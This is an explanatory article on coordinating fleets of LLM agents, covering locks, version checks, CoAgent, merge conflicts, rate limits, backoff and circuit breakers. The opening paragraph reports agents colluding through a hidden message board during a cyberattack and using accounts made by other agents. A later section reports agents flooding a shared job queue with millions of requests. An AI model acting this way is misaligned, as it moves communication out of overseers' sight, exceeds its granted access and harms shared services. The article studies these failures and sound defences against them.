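The best-known incidents with several agents involve unwanted cooperation rather than conflict. Anderson describes how OpenAI agents set up a hidden message board during a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face, and some reasoned that they should continue because others were. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 agents used accounts that other agents had created. Anderson therefore sees a difficult balance in training. Agents that readily defer to a group may avoid fights but join in harmful plans, while agents that hold firmly to their own tasks may resist such plans but fight over a shared codebase.

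## Locks, version checks and separate copies for agents

Decades ago, database designers defined exactly when the result of many programs changing the same data at once counts as correct, and they developed methods to guarantee it. Researchers have begun to test whether these methods also work for LLM agents, which read more widely and take far longer to act than conventional programs.

### Two successful agents and a wrong result

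*CoAgent* measured a conflict between two agents on a live Kubernetes cluster. A faulty update had left three services, including one called geo, running the wrong image (the packaged program that Kubernetes starts in a Pod). Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary, a test release of geo that would later receive a small share of real traffic. B was supposed to look up geo's current image and use it for the canary.

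| Time | Action | geo's image | Canary's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4.5 seconds | A lists the services and finds three with the wrong image | Wrong | Does not exist |
| 4.5 seconds | B reads geo's image | Wrong | Does not exist |
| 6.1 seconds | B creates the canary with that image | Wrong | Wrong |
| 8.2 seconds | A repairs the three services on its list | Right | Wrong |

Both agents reported success. A's final check listed the canary, but A treated it as unrelated to the fault. The canary had no running Pods yet, so the mistake would have stayed hidden until the release sent traffic to the canary.

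Simultaneous work is serializable if doing the jobs one after another could have produced the same result. If A had worked first, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had worked first, A would have found four services with the wrong image and repaired them all. The canary would have ended up with the right image in either order, so the actual result was not serializable.

The order of reads and changes leads to the same conclusion. If one agent reads something before another changes it, the reader must come first in any equivalent order. B read geo's image before A changed it, so B must come before A. But A listed the services before B added one, so A must also come before B.

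Giving each agent separate things to write, a common precaution, would not have helped here, because A changed only the three existing services and B only created a new one. A version check on the records they wrote would have passed, since nobody else had changed them. B's mistake came from a record that it read but did not write, so a check would have to cover everything an agent relied on.

### Two-phase locking

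One standard way to make simultaneous work serializable is two-phase locking:

1. Before a job reads something, it takes a shared lock. Other jobs can still read the same thing but cannot change it.
2. Before a job changes something, it takes an exclusive lock, which keeps all other jobs from reading or changing it.
3. The job keeps its locks until it has finished, then releases them.

In the canary case, both agents started by reading widely and so held many shared locks. B could not create the canary because A had locked the list of services, and A could not repair geo because B had locked geo's record. Each was waiting for the other, which is called a deadlock. After about 16 seconds, the software cancelled B's work and released its locks so that A could continue. B started again but soon had to wait for A to finish. The result was correct, but the run took 53.1 seconds, compared with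 50.2 seconds when the agents ran one after the other.

### Optimistic concurrency control

The other standard method, optimistic concurrency control, assumes that conflicts are rare and checks for them at the end:

1. The job reads without locks, and the software records what it has read.
2. The job makes its changes in a private draft.
3. When the job finishes, the software checks whether anyone has changed anything that the job read.
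4. If nothing has changed, the software publishes the whole draft at once. Otherwise it discards the draft and the job starts again.

This amounts to a version check on everything the job read. B had first surveyed the whole cluster, so all three of A's repairs counted as conflicts, although only the repair to geo affected B's task. B lost about 32 seconds of work, and the run took 63.7 seconds.

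### Why both methods suit agents badly

Both methods were practical for databases because a typical job takes milliseconds. An agent may hold a lock for minutes while it works, and everyone else who needs the file has to wait. Under optimistic control, a restart throws away minutes of paid computation.

Agents also read much more than they need, for example by searching a whole codebase. Suppose an agent works for half an hour, and others change each file at random, once every 100 hours on average. If the agent reads five files, the chance that at least one changes before it finishes is about 2.5%. If it reads 200 files, the chance is 63%, and the agent would need 2.7 attempts on average.

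Some actions also cannot be held in a private draft. An agent repairing a live cluster has to apply a change to see whether it works, and nobody can take back a sent email. Locking has the same problem when the software cancels an agent to break a deadlock, because it must then undo whatever that agent has already done.

Cursor's developers tried both approaches with agents that chose tasks from a shared file. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held locks too long, forgot to release them or changed the file without a lock. Twenty agents achieved only as much as two or three would have. Version checks were simpler and more reliable, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that more prompting did not teach the agents to use locks properly.

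Some of these problems arose because agents had to manage the locks themselves. In *AgentRoom* (2026), a shared workspace for coding agents, the software rejected claims to files that another agent had already claimed, and all seven runs of one task succeeded. When agents announced their claims in a chat instead, one of two runs failed because both agents claimed files at the same moment and neither noticed the conflict. Nine runs are too few to measure the difference, but the failure shows how agents that rely on chat messages instead of locks can miss a conflict.

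A lock can also protect the wrong thing. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents building a compiler together. Each agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared Git repository, and if two chose the same task, Git made the second pick another. This worked while there were many separate tasks. When the agents began to compile the Linux kernel, a single huge task, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files. Each agent tested the new compiler on a different random selection of the rest, so the agents found different bugs.

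### An order fixed at launch

Unlike an ordinary database program, an LLM agent can read about a change, judge whether it affects its own task and correct only the part that depended on the old information. *CoAgent* proposes software of the same name that uses this ability.

CoAgent places the agents in a fixed order at launch. They all work at once, but the result should be the same as if they had worked in that order. All their tool calls pass through the software, which applies three rules:

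- **Reads:** An agent sees changes by agents ahead of it in the order, but not by agents behind it.
- **Notices:** If an agent changes something that an agent behind it has already read, the software notifies the agent behind. That agent decides whether the change matters and repairs its work if necessary.
- **Writes:** Changes take effect immediately. If two agents' changes to one record arrive in the wrong order, the software can undo the one that came too soon and apply both in the right order.

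Notices go only from agents earlier in the order to later ones, because two-way notices could keep agents revising their work forever. Suppose x and y are both 8. One agent must set x to half of y, and the other must set y to half of x. Both read 8 and write 4. If each then learns of the other's change, both write 2, then 1, then 0.5, and so on. With a fixed order, the first agent sets x to 4 and never has to revise it. The second learns that x is now 4, sets y to 2 and stops, the same result as if they had worked one after the other.

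Before changing anything, every tool saves what it will need to undo the change. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first makes a copy. If an action can't be undone, such as a payment, the agent has to wait until every agent ahead of it has finished. An agent near the back of a large fleet could wait a long time to send one email.

In the canary case, A was ahead of B. When A repaired geo, B received a notice, reread geo's image and corrected the canary with a single command. B finished the correction 6.4 seconds after A's change, and the rest of its work remained valid.

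| Method in the canary case | Time | Canary's image |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 seconds | Right |
| Both at once, no coordination | 31.8 seconds | Wrong |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 seconds | Right |
| Optimistic concurrency control | 63.7 seconds | Right |
| CoAgent | 32.8 seconds | Right |

### Results on ten workloads

The researchers compared the methods on ten workloads, five from simulated office work and five from repairs on a live cluster. The original tasks did not conflict, so the researchers added a second agent to each workload and designed its task to conflict with the first agent's. They ran every workload ten times with each method, using the inexpensive model DeepSeek v4 flash. A run passed only if its result could have come from running the two agents one after the other, in either order.

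| Method | Speed (one after the other = 1) | Token cost (one after the other = 1) | Interruptions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 | About 1 | None |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | Substantially above 1 | 0.81 deadlocks |
| Optimistic concurrency control | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 restarts |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | None |

Without coordination, 13% of runs passed. Both database methods raised the pass rate sharply but lost nearly all the time saved by running the agents in parallel. CoAgent kept most of that saving, and its pass rate was about 5% below that of running the agents one after the other.

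The low pass rate without coordination does not show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks that would conflict. That choice also put optimistic control at a disadvantage, since it needs few restarts when conflicts are rare. Each run had only two agents, so the results do not show how many notices an agent in a large fleet would have to handle.

CoAgent also depends on the agents' judgement. In five of its 100 runs, an agent received a notice and misjudged whether it mattered. If each conflict independently carries a 5% risk of such a mistake, a fleet with 20 conflicts has a 64% chance of at least one mistake. The researchers expect stronger models to make fewer mistakes. Locks and version checks don't require agents to make this judgement, so companies may still prefer them where a wrong result would do serious harm.

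The software also needs a record of what every tool call reads and changes. CoAgent cannot track the commands that agents often type directly into a command line, so it has a separate agent build tools on request, each with a list of what the tool reads and changes. In a test with 71 cluster tasks, this agent built 25 tools, half of them during the first 13 tasks. If a list is incomplete, agents can conflict without receiving a notice. *CoAgent* reports that a similar system, S-Bus, could not detect 74% of agents' reads in one programming test.

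### Separate working copies

Programmers have long avoided many of these conflicts by working on separate copies of the code. If two agents edit different functions in the same file in a shared folder, each may save its own version of the whole file, and the second save erases the first agent's work. With Git, each agent can edit its own copy. Git later compares both copies with the version they started from, keeps every change that only one agent made, and reports a conflict where both changed the same lines.

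In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) tested this arrangement. A manager agent divided the work, and "engineer" agents each worked in a separate copy, ran tests and submitted their changes. If a submission conflicted with the main version, the engineer that submitted it had to resolve the conflict.

On PaperBench, in which agents recreate the code behind research papers, a manager with two engineers scored 63.3% using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and separate copies of the workspace, according to Yang and colleagues. When the group shared one workspace, it scored 55.5%, slightly below the 57.2% scored by a single agent. On a second test, which involved writing Python libraries, a manager with four engineers scored 59.1% and a single agent scored 53.1%.

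The group took 15% longer than the single agent on PaperBench and cost about twice as much. On the libraries, it took more than twice as long and cost about four times as much. The group could also take more steps in total, but this probably does not explain its better scores, because the single agent's results improved only slightly or got worse when Geng and Neubig doubled its step limit.

The CooperBench pairs also used separate copies and did worse than a single agent, but they merged their work only once, at the end. Geng and Neubig's engineers merged repeatedly, and the manager assigned a task only after the work it depended on was in the main version.

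Separate copies are of little use for a live cluster or a production database, because the agents have to act on the original. Copies would not have prevented the canary error even if the cluster's settings had been files in Git. A's copy would have contained three repaired files, B's copy would have contained a new file with the wrong image, and Git would have merged them without reporting a conflict.

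### How often changes conflict

Ogenrwot and Businge's conflict rate of 27.67% comes from a small part of the available pull requests. Of 932,791 requests, they kept the 142,652 that were still open or had been closed without merging. They could reconstruct the merge for 107,026 of these, and 29,609 conflicted with the main version. They list another 75,924 as clean and state no result for the remaining 1,493. Excluding those would raise the rate to 28.1%.

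Leaving out the accepted requests makes a much larger difference. If no request outside the sample had conflicted, the rate for all 932,791 requests would be about 3%. The true rate is probably higher, because accepted requests can conflict too. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) replayed 5,936 merges between accepted requests that had edited some of the same source files, and 21.1% conflicted.

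The rate also depends on which products are in the sample. OpenAI's Codex submitted 69% of the requests that Ogenrwot and Businge tested and had the highest conflict rate, 31.9%. GitHub Copilot had the lowest, 15.2%. The study has no matching figure for human programmers. It cites earlier research on 2,731 Java projects, in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work, but that figure covers completed merges, so the two rates are not comparable.

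A typical conflicting request had conflicts in two files, but a few had very large conflicts, which raised the average to more than four files and 540 lines.

Assigning different files to different agents does not prevent all of these conflicts. Subramanian and colleagues examined 167 conflicts between pairs of agents' requests, and in 79 of them (47.3%) the two agents had edited entirely different files. This can happen when the agents start from different versions of the project. Suppose one agent starts on Monday and edits file 1. On Tuesday a programmer changes the same lines of file 1 in the main version. On Wednesday another agent copies the updated project and edits only file 2. Its copy includes Tuesday's change, so Git reports a conflict in file 1 when it merges the two agents' work.

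Subramanian and colleagues tried to rebuild the 79 pairs so that both agents' changes started from the same version. They managed this for 48 pairs, all of which merged cleanly. In the example, the Monday agent's work conflicts with the main version, and the Wednesday agent is not at fault. If agents update their copies often, they find such conflicts sooner and have less work to redo.

Git takes a median of 0.02 seconds to test a merge, so Subramanian and colleagues advise checking every pair of open requests when the code is available locally. At that speed, checking all 4,950 pairs among 100 open requests would take less than two minutes.

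### Conflicts in meaning

A clean merge shows only that the two sets of changes fit together as text. Xu and colleagues describe two other kinds of conflict that Git cannot detect. In a build conflict, the merged program does not compile, for example because one agent added a required input to a function and the other still calls the function without it. In a semantic conflict, the program compiles but behaves incorrectly.

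*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) illustrates a semantic conflict with an online price list. One agent speeds up the program by keeping recently used prices in a temporary store, called a cache. It also changes the existing update function to remove the old price from the cache whenever a price changes. Meanwhile, another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Each change works alone. After the merge, a customer looks up a price of 100, the new function lowers it to 80, and the next customer still sees the cached price of 100.

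Xia and colleagues measured such failures by running the same tests on each agent's change alone and on the merged code, and counting only tests that failed after merging. In one experiment, they changed how other code had to call 12 functions from Django, a widely used web framework. An agent using GPT-5.5 wrote code that relied on the old versions. In 105 of 108 runs, the code merged cleanly but failed a test. When the agent received a short message describing the other change, 89 of 108 runs succeeded.

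The researchers also had agents redo 417 pairs of related changes from Django's history. Combining the changes caused a failure in only one of 834 runs. Programmers had already reviewed and accepted the original changes, so they had probably removed any incompatibilities. It is therefore still unknown how often agents' unreviewed work would fail in this way. The messages in the first experiment were also accurate and described finished work, whereas an agent in a real fleet might only be able to describe an unfinished plan.

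A model can sometimes reconcile changes that Git cannot. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) compared ways of merging work by pairs of Claude Opus 4.8 agents. When the agents knew about each other, ordinary Git merging gave pass rates of 18% and 49% in two sets of results, and having another model reconcile the changes raised them to 26% and 57%. Many runs still failed, so the merging method was only part of the problem.

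Running tests before every merge catches more conflicts in meaning, but it can slow a large fleet. Cursor's agents made about 1,000 changes an hour at their peak. If the tests took five minutes and the system handled one change at a time, it could accept only 12 an hour. When the developers required every change to leave the program free of errors, one small mistake could stop all progress, and many agents tried to fix it at once. Lin therefore accepted a low, steady error rate and recommended fixing the remaining errors before release. This may be reasonable for an experimental web browser, but a live service needs stricter checks.

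### Coordination failures and concurrency failures

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures researchers blame on poor coordination or communication are really concurrency failures, caused by the timing of reads and changes to shared state. They limit the claim to cases where one agent can change shared data while another is thinking. If they are right, developers should prioritize version checks, locks or separate copies over better communication between agents.

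The canary case supports the argument, since B's only mistake was to rely on information that went out of date. *CoAgent*'s conclusion that no stronger model would have acted differently goes too far, because A's final check did list the canary, and a more careful agent might have noticed that it had the wrong image.

Yang and colleagues also rely on failure counts from earlier studies, which are weaker evidence. They count two kinds of failure from *Silo-Bench* (2026), a test in which each agent holds part of the information needed for an answer, that together make up 67.1%. In one, agents answer before hearing from enough of the others. A rule that made them wait could prevent this, so it can reasonably be called a concurrency failure. In the other, agents submit different answers, which can also happen when one of them reasons badly. The two often occur in the same run, so many of those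 runs may have had a single underlying problem.

"Inter-agent misalignment" made up 36.9% of failures in a study known as MAST. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists failures in this category such as not asking for clarification, drifting away from the task, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. Some of these could result from outdated information, but most could happen even if the agents took turns. Agents in CooperBench also often broke their promises, which neither a lock nor a version check would prevent.

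Yang and colleagues argue that better models will not be enough, because conflicts become more likely as fleets grow. If each pair of agents has a 1% chance of a conflict, ten agents have a 36% chance of at least one, and 50 agents are almost certain to have one. But agents can often resolve a conflict before it causes a failure. Carlini's agents dealt with frequent merge conflicts themselves, and Cursor removed a separate agent for resolving conflicts because the workers could manage without it.

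Researchers could test the claim more directly by having agents do the same tasks simultaneously and then one after the other. Running them one after the other would eliminate failures caused by timing but not those caused by poor reasoning. It eliminated nearly all the failures in CoAgent's ten workloads, but those tasks were designed to conflict. The same comparison on ordinary tasks would show what share of failures could be prevented by locks, version checks and separate copies.

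## Limiting how fast agents act on a shared resource

Version checks keep one agent from overwriting another's work, but they don't stop a service from receiving more requests than it can handle. The early internet had this problem, and engineers solved it by changing how fast each computer sent data.

### The congestion collapse of 1986

In October 1986 the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) traced much of the problem to the sending computers.

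Computers send data in packets, and the receiver acknowledges those that arrive. If an acknowledgement takes too long, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends it again. On a busy network, packets wait in queues, so senders also resend packets that are still on their way. The copies lengthen the queues, which causes senders to resend even more packets.

Jacobson and a colleague, Mike Karels, changed the software so that senders judged delays more accurately and waited longer after each failed attempt. Each sender also limited how many packets it had in transit. It raised this limit by about one packet per round trip while packets were arriving, and halved it when one went missing.

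To test the new rule, Jacobson had four pairs of computers share one link. Under the old rule, 4,000 of 11,000 packets were repeats, and one sender got a sixteenth of the fastest sender's data rate. Under the new rule, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and the slowest senders got more than half the rate of the fastest. According to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*, the solution is still in use.

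### How unequal shares draw together

Engineers call the rule additive increase, multiplicative decrease. Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, showed that it can also even out the senders' shares. In their model, senders do not know the link's capacity, how many others are using it or how fast the others send. They receive only a signal that the link is overloaded or not:

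not overloaded: new rate = old rate + a

overloaded: new rate = b × old rate, where b is between 0 and 1

Suppose the link can carry 100 packets a second, a is 10 and b is 0.5. Sender A starts at 74 packets a second and sender B at 10.

| Moment | A | B | Total | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 74 | 10 | 84 | 64 |
| First overload | 84 | 20 | 104 | 64 |
| After halving | 42 | 10 | 52 | 32 |
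| Second overload | 72 | 40 | 112 | 32 |
| After halving | 36 | 20 | 56 | 16 |
| Third overload | 66 | 50 | 116 | 16 |
| After halving | 33 | 25 | 58 | 8 |

Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the gap unchanged, and halving both rates halves it. If the senders instead subtracted a fixed amount during an overload, the gap would stay at 64 until B reached zero. If they multiplied their rates both to speed up and to slow down, A would always send 7.4 times as much as B. The rule's drawback is that the total rate keeps swinging, so the link is sometimes half empty.

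This works only if everyone follows the rule. If A ignores the signal and stays at 84, B alternates between 10 and 20. The proof also assumes that all senders receive the signal and react at the same time. Chiu and Jain warned that they could not guarantee equal shares if the delays differed greatly, as they would among agents that take anywhere from seconds to minutes to think. *Extended Analysis of Binary Congestion Control* (Gorinsky and Vin, 2002) later disproved Chiu and Jain's claim that no other stable rule of this kind reaches equal shares faster.

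Jacobson acknowledged that senders could keep total traffic within capacity but could not ensure that each got a fair share. Only the gateway where their traffic meets has enough information to do that. It could drop most of the packets from a computer that takes more than its share.

### Agents that flooded a job queue

Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or one for every 20,500 requests. Anthropic did not report how many jobs the system could have accepted, so these figures don't show how much work the excess requests prevented.

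Flooding a queue can make sense for each agent. Suppose ten agents each send one request a second and the queue picks requests at random, so each agent gets a tenth of the places. An agent that starts sending 30 requests a second sends 30 of the 39 requests and gets 77% of the places. If all ten do this, each gets a tenth again, but the queue has to handle 300 requests a second instead of ten. If one agent then went back to one request a second, it would get only 0.4% of the places.

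Companies can face the same incentive. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) mentions that competing crawlers accidentally knocked small code-hosting sites offline while downloading training data for language models.

### Why similar agents collide

Eighteen of the 30 agents chose the same branch name, "mvp-game-loop". In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to create something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. They could have used messages to divide up the projects.

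According to Anthropic, agents with the same model, instructions and information take very similar actions. They also tend to act at similar times. If 30 copies start together, many will reach the same step at about the same moment. If a service rejects all their requests, they will retry at about the same time because they follow the same retry rule.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* shows how agents sharing two servers can oscillate between them. Sixteen agents using GPT-6 Luna each had one job to send to either server A, which accepted six jobs a round, or server B, which accepted two. They could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents first chose A. The ten that A rejected then all moved to B, which had been idle, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. The jobs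 took four rounds, although the servers could have finished them in two. When the researchers hid the request counts, the jobs finished sooner.

Telling agents to differ does not fully solve the problem. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked pairs of models and pairs of people to name something, such as a city, and rewarded them for giving different answers. Two copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Raising the models' temperature, a setting that controls how random their text is, reduced the gap but did not close it.

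### Backoff and jitter

*ContinuityBench* (2026) describes a hundred clients switching at once to a backup model provider that accepted 15 requests a minute. The provider rejected most of them, and each rejected client waited exactly two seconds before trying again. The clients therefore kept returning together, and the provider could not recover.

Backoff means waiting longer after each failure, and jitter adds a random part to the wait. Suppose ten agents each pick one of W one-second slots, and requests fail if they share a slot. The chance that a given agent has its slot to itself is:

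(1 − 1/W)^9

| Slots to choose from | Chance of having a slot alone |
|---|---|
| 1 (everyone waits equally long) | 0% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 20 | 63% |
| 40 | 80% |
| 80 | 89% |

Longer waits without jitter would not help, because all ten agents would still retry at the same time. Doubling the number of slots after each failure lets agents retry quickly after a small collision and spreads them out after a large one.

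*ContinuityBench* recommends waiting 2^a seconds plus a random fraction of a second, up to a maximum of 30 seconds, where a is the number of attempts. This is very little jitter for 100 clients, because wait times on the same attempt would differ by less than a second, and from the fifth attempt every client would wait exactly 30 seconds. Choosing each wait at random from the whole range up to the maximum would spread the clients out more. Even then, at 15 requests a minute, the last of the 100 clients would wait more than six minutes.

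### Retries that outlast the overload

Backoff spreads retries out but does not limit their number. Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this in *Cancellation Is Not Enough* on a real server running a language model. Requests arrived at 60% of the server's capacity, except during a 107-second surge at 2.7 times capacity. Clients gave up on a request after two minutes and tried up to three more times.

Without retries, normal service returned eight to nine minutes after the surge, but with them the server answered none of the requests that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge. If every request leads to four attempts, a load of 60% of capacity becomes 240%, so the overload sustains itself, much as it did in 1986.

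Cancelling abandoned requests did not restore service in any run. Each retry went to the back of the queue and typically reached the processor less than half a second before its deadline. Two other remedies worked when cancellation was off. A retry budget, which limited retries to 10% of first attempts, restored service but left many requests from the surge unanswered. Joining each retry to the work already under way for the same request answered every request, though some late. This second remedy failed when cancellation was immediate, because the work stopped before the retry could join it. Delaying cancellation by ten seconds made it effective again.

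Zhang and Wang used artificial requests and a single graphics processor. The choice between the two remedies matters for an agent because the agent may be unable to finish its task without the answer.

### Randomness from the system

A developer could ask each agent to choose its own random wait, but models often base such choices on the contents of their instructions. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari gave groups of four agents a task in which about a third should take part (*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, 2026). The agents could not communicate, and their instructions included an identifier, a long string of digits and letters.

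When all four agents in a group had the same identifier, 91% of groups using GPT-6 Sol and 88% using Gemini 3.8 Flash chose unanimously. If the agents had chosen independently, 19% and 22% would have done so. The models behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and took part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. Giving agents different identifiers did not always help. When the identifiers began with their creation time and the researchers had created them in the same millisecond, about 95% of agents took part.

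Even when agents were explicitly told to choose at random and independently, 61% and 69% of the groups with a shared identifier were unanimous. But when software gave each agent its own random number, in all 768 answers the agent took part if its number was below one third and declined otherwise.

Some models do not benefit from random numbers without further instructions. The table gives the average number of jobs that groups completed, out of a possible eight, in the experiment with nine agents and two servers described earlier.

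| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

The Haiku agents didn't use their numbers until the researchers told those with a number below 0.22 to use server B and the others to use server A. The agents then followed the rule exactly, and groups completed 7.46 jobs on average. The average was below eight because the number of agents that drew below 0.22 varied. Software that assigned seven agents to A and two to B would complete all eight jobs. By the same reasoning, a service that rejects a request could choose a random wait for that agent and refuse the request until that wait ends.

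### Limits that the resource enforces

If a prompt asks agents to make no more than one request a second, an agent that ignores it gets more places in the queue, unless the queue itself accepts only one request per agent per second. None of these studies compared the two kinds of rate limit directly, but evidence from similar rules favours enforcement. Cursor's agents misused locks despite repeated prompting, while Paliskara and colleagues helped their teams of agents by blocking checkout until agents had read their messages.

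In April 2026, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues started 11 coding agents that shared one account with a model provider. Three lost their connections and stopped, each after using about 45,000 tokens. *HiveMind* (2026) describes the program the researchers built in response, which enforces a limit on simultaneous requests. Every request to the provider must pass through it. The program raises the limit slightly while responses are fast and halves it when responses slow down or requests fail. It also retries failed requests itself, so most errors never reach the agents.

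The researchers tested the program with simulated agents and a simulated provider that accepted 50 requests a minute. Five agents finished without the program. With ten agents, all failed without it and one failed with it. In a replay of the April incident with 11 agents, none failed in one test with every feature on, seven failed without the shared retries, and one failed without the adjustable limit. The benefit therefore came mostly from having a single program coordinate retries, and the test provides little evidence about additive increase and multiplicative decrease.

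The simulation exaggerates the program's benefit because its agents gave up at the first error, while real agents' software often retries. In tests on two real servers that queued requests themselves, no agents failed, with or without the program. *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (2025) points out that a central program can also become a bottleneck.

Per-agent limits work only if the service can tell agents apart, and an agent with access to several accounts could exceed its share. Limits also don't determine which jobs matter most. In Paliskara and colleagues' study of a queue for software changes, single agents merged the more valuable of two changes first in 97–100% of cases, but teams did so in only 19–49%.

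### Waiting before correcting an agent

A stabilisation window could delay a correction to an agent's work until the problem has persisted for some time. *When to Intervene?* (2026) supports this for single agents. In computer tasks, agents corrected 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) without help, typically within two steps. Supervising software that reacted at once would often have interrupted agents about to fix their own mistakes.

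Applying this to fleets is an inference. The software should probably count an agent's steps rather than seconds, because one step can take several minutes. A longer wait would also give more agents time to copy a mistake before another agent repairs it. In the canary case, one agent copied a wrong setting about two seconds before another repaired it.

A window could also delay the agent's own change until it is clear that the change is still needed. If the software then rejected the change, any work the agent had meanwhile built on it might no longer be valid. Even an accepted change could be out of date by the time it takes effect, so it would need a version check.

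### Slowing agents that repeat themselves

A damping mechanism for agents could count how often an agent repeats an action or reverses someone else's change, and slow the agent down once the count gets too high. *Wink* (2026) describes a milder version for coding agents. If an agent keeps rereading an unchanged file, for example, the system sends it a message to use what it has already read. Agents recovered in 90.93% of cases with one such message and 79.07% of cases with several.

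In *Wink*, a language model judged whether the agents had recovered. Some would probably have recovered without the advice, since agents in *When to Intervene?* corrected many of their own errors. *Wink* also tests advice to individual agents, whereas damping in a fleet would restrict what an agent can do to shared data.

Penalizing agents for each revert could punish the wrong one. When Cyberbot II damaged references on Wikipedia and AnomieBOT repaired them, such a penalty would have fallen on AnomieBOT. If several agents share an account, penalizing the account would slow all of them. It would be better to count only reverts that new information doesn't explain, but that requires a record of why each agent acted.

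Damping can also interrupt a series of changes that belong together. Suppose an agent is renaming a function in 12 files and the system blocks it after seven. The other five files still use the old name, so the program no longer works, and other agents may mistakenly try to fix the seven that were right.

### Circuit breakers and unfinished work

A circuit breaker could act on failed requests, spending or the number of changes per minute. The breaker in *HiveMind* rejects all requests for ten seconds if at least half of a recent group of 20 or more have failed, then lets one through as a test. *HiveMind* does not measure the breaker's effect separately. If the breaker counts all agents' requests together, one agent that sends 30 failing requests a second could trigger it within a second and block every other agent's requests. Counting each agent's requests separately would avoid this but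 could miss an overload to which every agent contributes a little.

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. Agyemang and colleagues note that an agent that dies partway through a task leaves modified files behind and loses the information it has gathered. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by groups of agents. In one part of the sample, the surrounding software rather than an agent ended nearly half of the runs. Agents or software detected a fault in a third of all the runs, but the response never removed the fault's effects. Returning to saved local copies of the work would have helped in only a few cases.

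None of these studies measured the damage from pausing a fleet of real agents mid-task. A cautious design would stop an agent immediately if its next action could cause harm, and let the others finish or undo their current change first. Each agent would need to record what it had completed. When it resumed, it would have to reread the shared data and renew any locks, because both could have changed during the pause.

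Restarting all the agents at once would recreate the original overload, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises letting delayed work back in at a controlled rate. If a service can take on three agents a minute, a fleet of 30 needs ten minutes to restart, and the software has to set the order.

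## Dividing authority among agents

Locks and rate limits determine when an agent may act, but they don't resolve conflicts between agents with different goals, so the people in charge also need a way to decide whose choice stands. They can give each agent its own resources, rank the agents, appoint a coordinator, let the agents negotiate, or charge them for what they use.

### Five ways to share 100 hours

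Suppose a computing cluster has 100 machine-hours available tonight. Agent A could use 80 of them, of which the first 40 are worth $3 each to its user and the other 40 are worth $1 each. Agent B could use 60 hours, worth $2 each to its user.

| Method | A gets | B gets | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent owns half | 50 | 50 | $230 |
| A has priority | 80 | 20 | $200 |
| B has priority | 40 | 60 | $240 |
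| A coordinator who knows the values decides | 40 | 60 | $240 |
| Each hour costs $1.50 | 40 | 60 | $240 |

A designer can assign ownership without knowing what work the agents do, but in this example A spends ten hours on jobs worth $10 in total while B runs out of time for jobs worth $20. Negotiation can correct this. If A sells those ten hours to B for $15, each gains $5.

Fixed priority is quick and predictable, but the outcome depends on which agent ranks first. A coordinator finds the best division only if the agents report their true values. If A reports that every hour is worth $3, it gets 80 hours and the total value falls to $200. A price between $1 and $2 an hour leads to the best division without anyone reporting a value, but it favours users with more money. At $1.50 an hour, B could buy only 40 hours if its user had $60.

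### Matching the remedy to the conflict

*Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) matches such methods to five types of conflict between programs that run telecommunications networks. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the organisation that develops internet standards. It expires on 12 December 2026 and reports no experiments. The table splits the second type, conflicts of degree, into two rows.

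| Conflict | Example | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Flat contradiction | One agent must keep a cell's data rate below 5 megabits a second, another above 8 | Priority, or refusing a request |
| Competing objectives | A minimum bandwidth and a maximum cost | Weighing the benefits, negotiation |
| Scarce resource | Several agents need the same link | Prices, fixed shares, priority queues |
| Order of actions | The result depends on which agent changes a device first | Taking turns, priority |
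| Interfering effects | One agent tilts an antenna to improve coverage, and a power-saving feature cancels the gain | Simulation beforehand, checks afterwards |
| Standing rule | An agent's plan breaks a setting that an engineer made by hand | Precedence, or turning the rule into a goal that agents can weigh |

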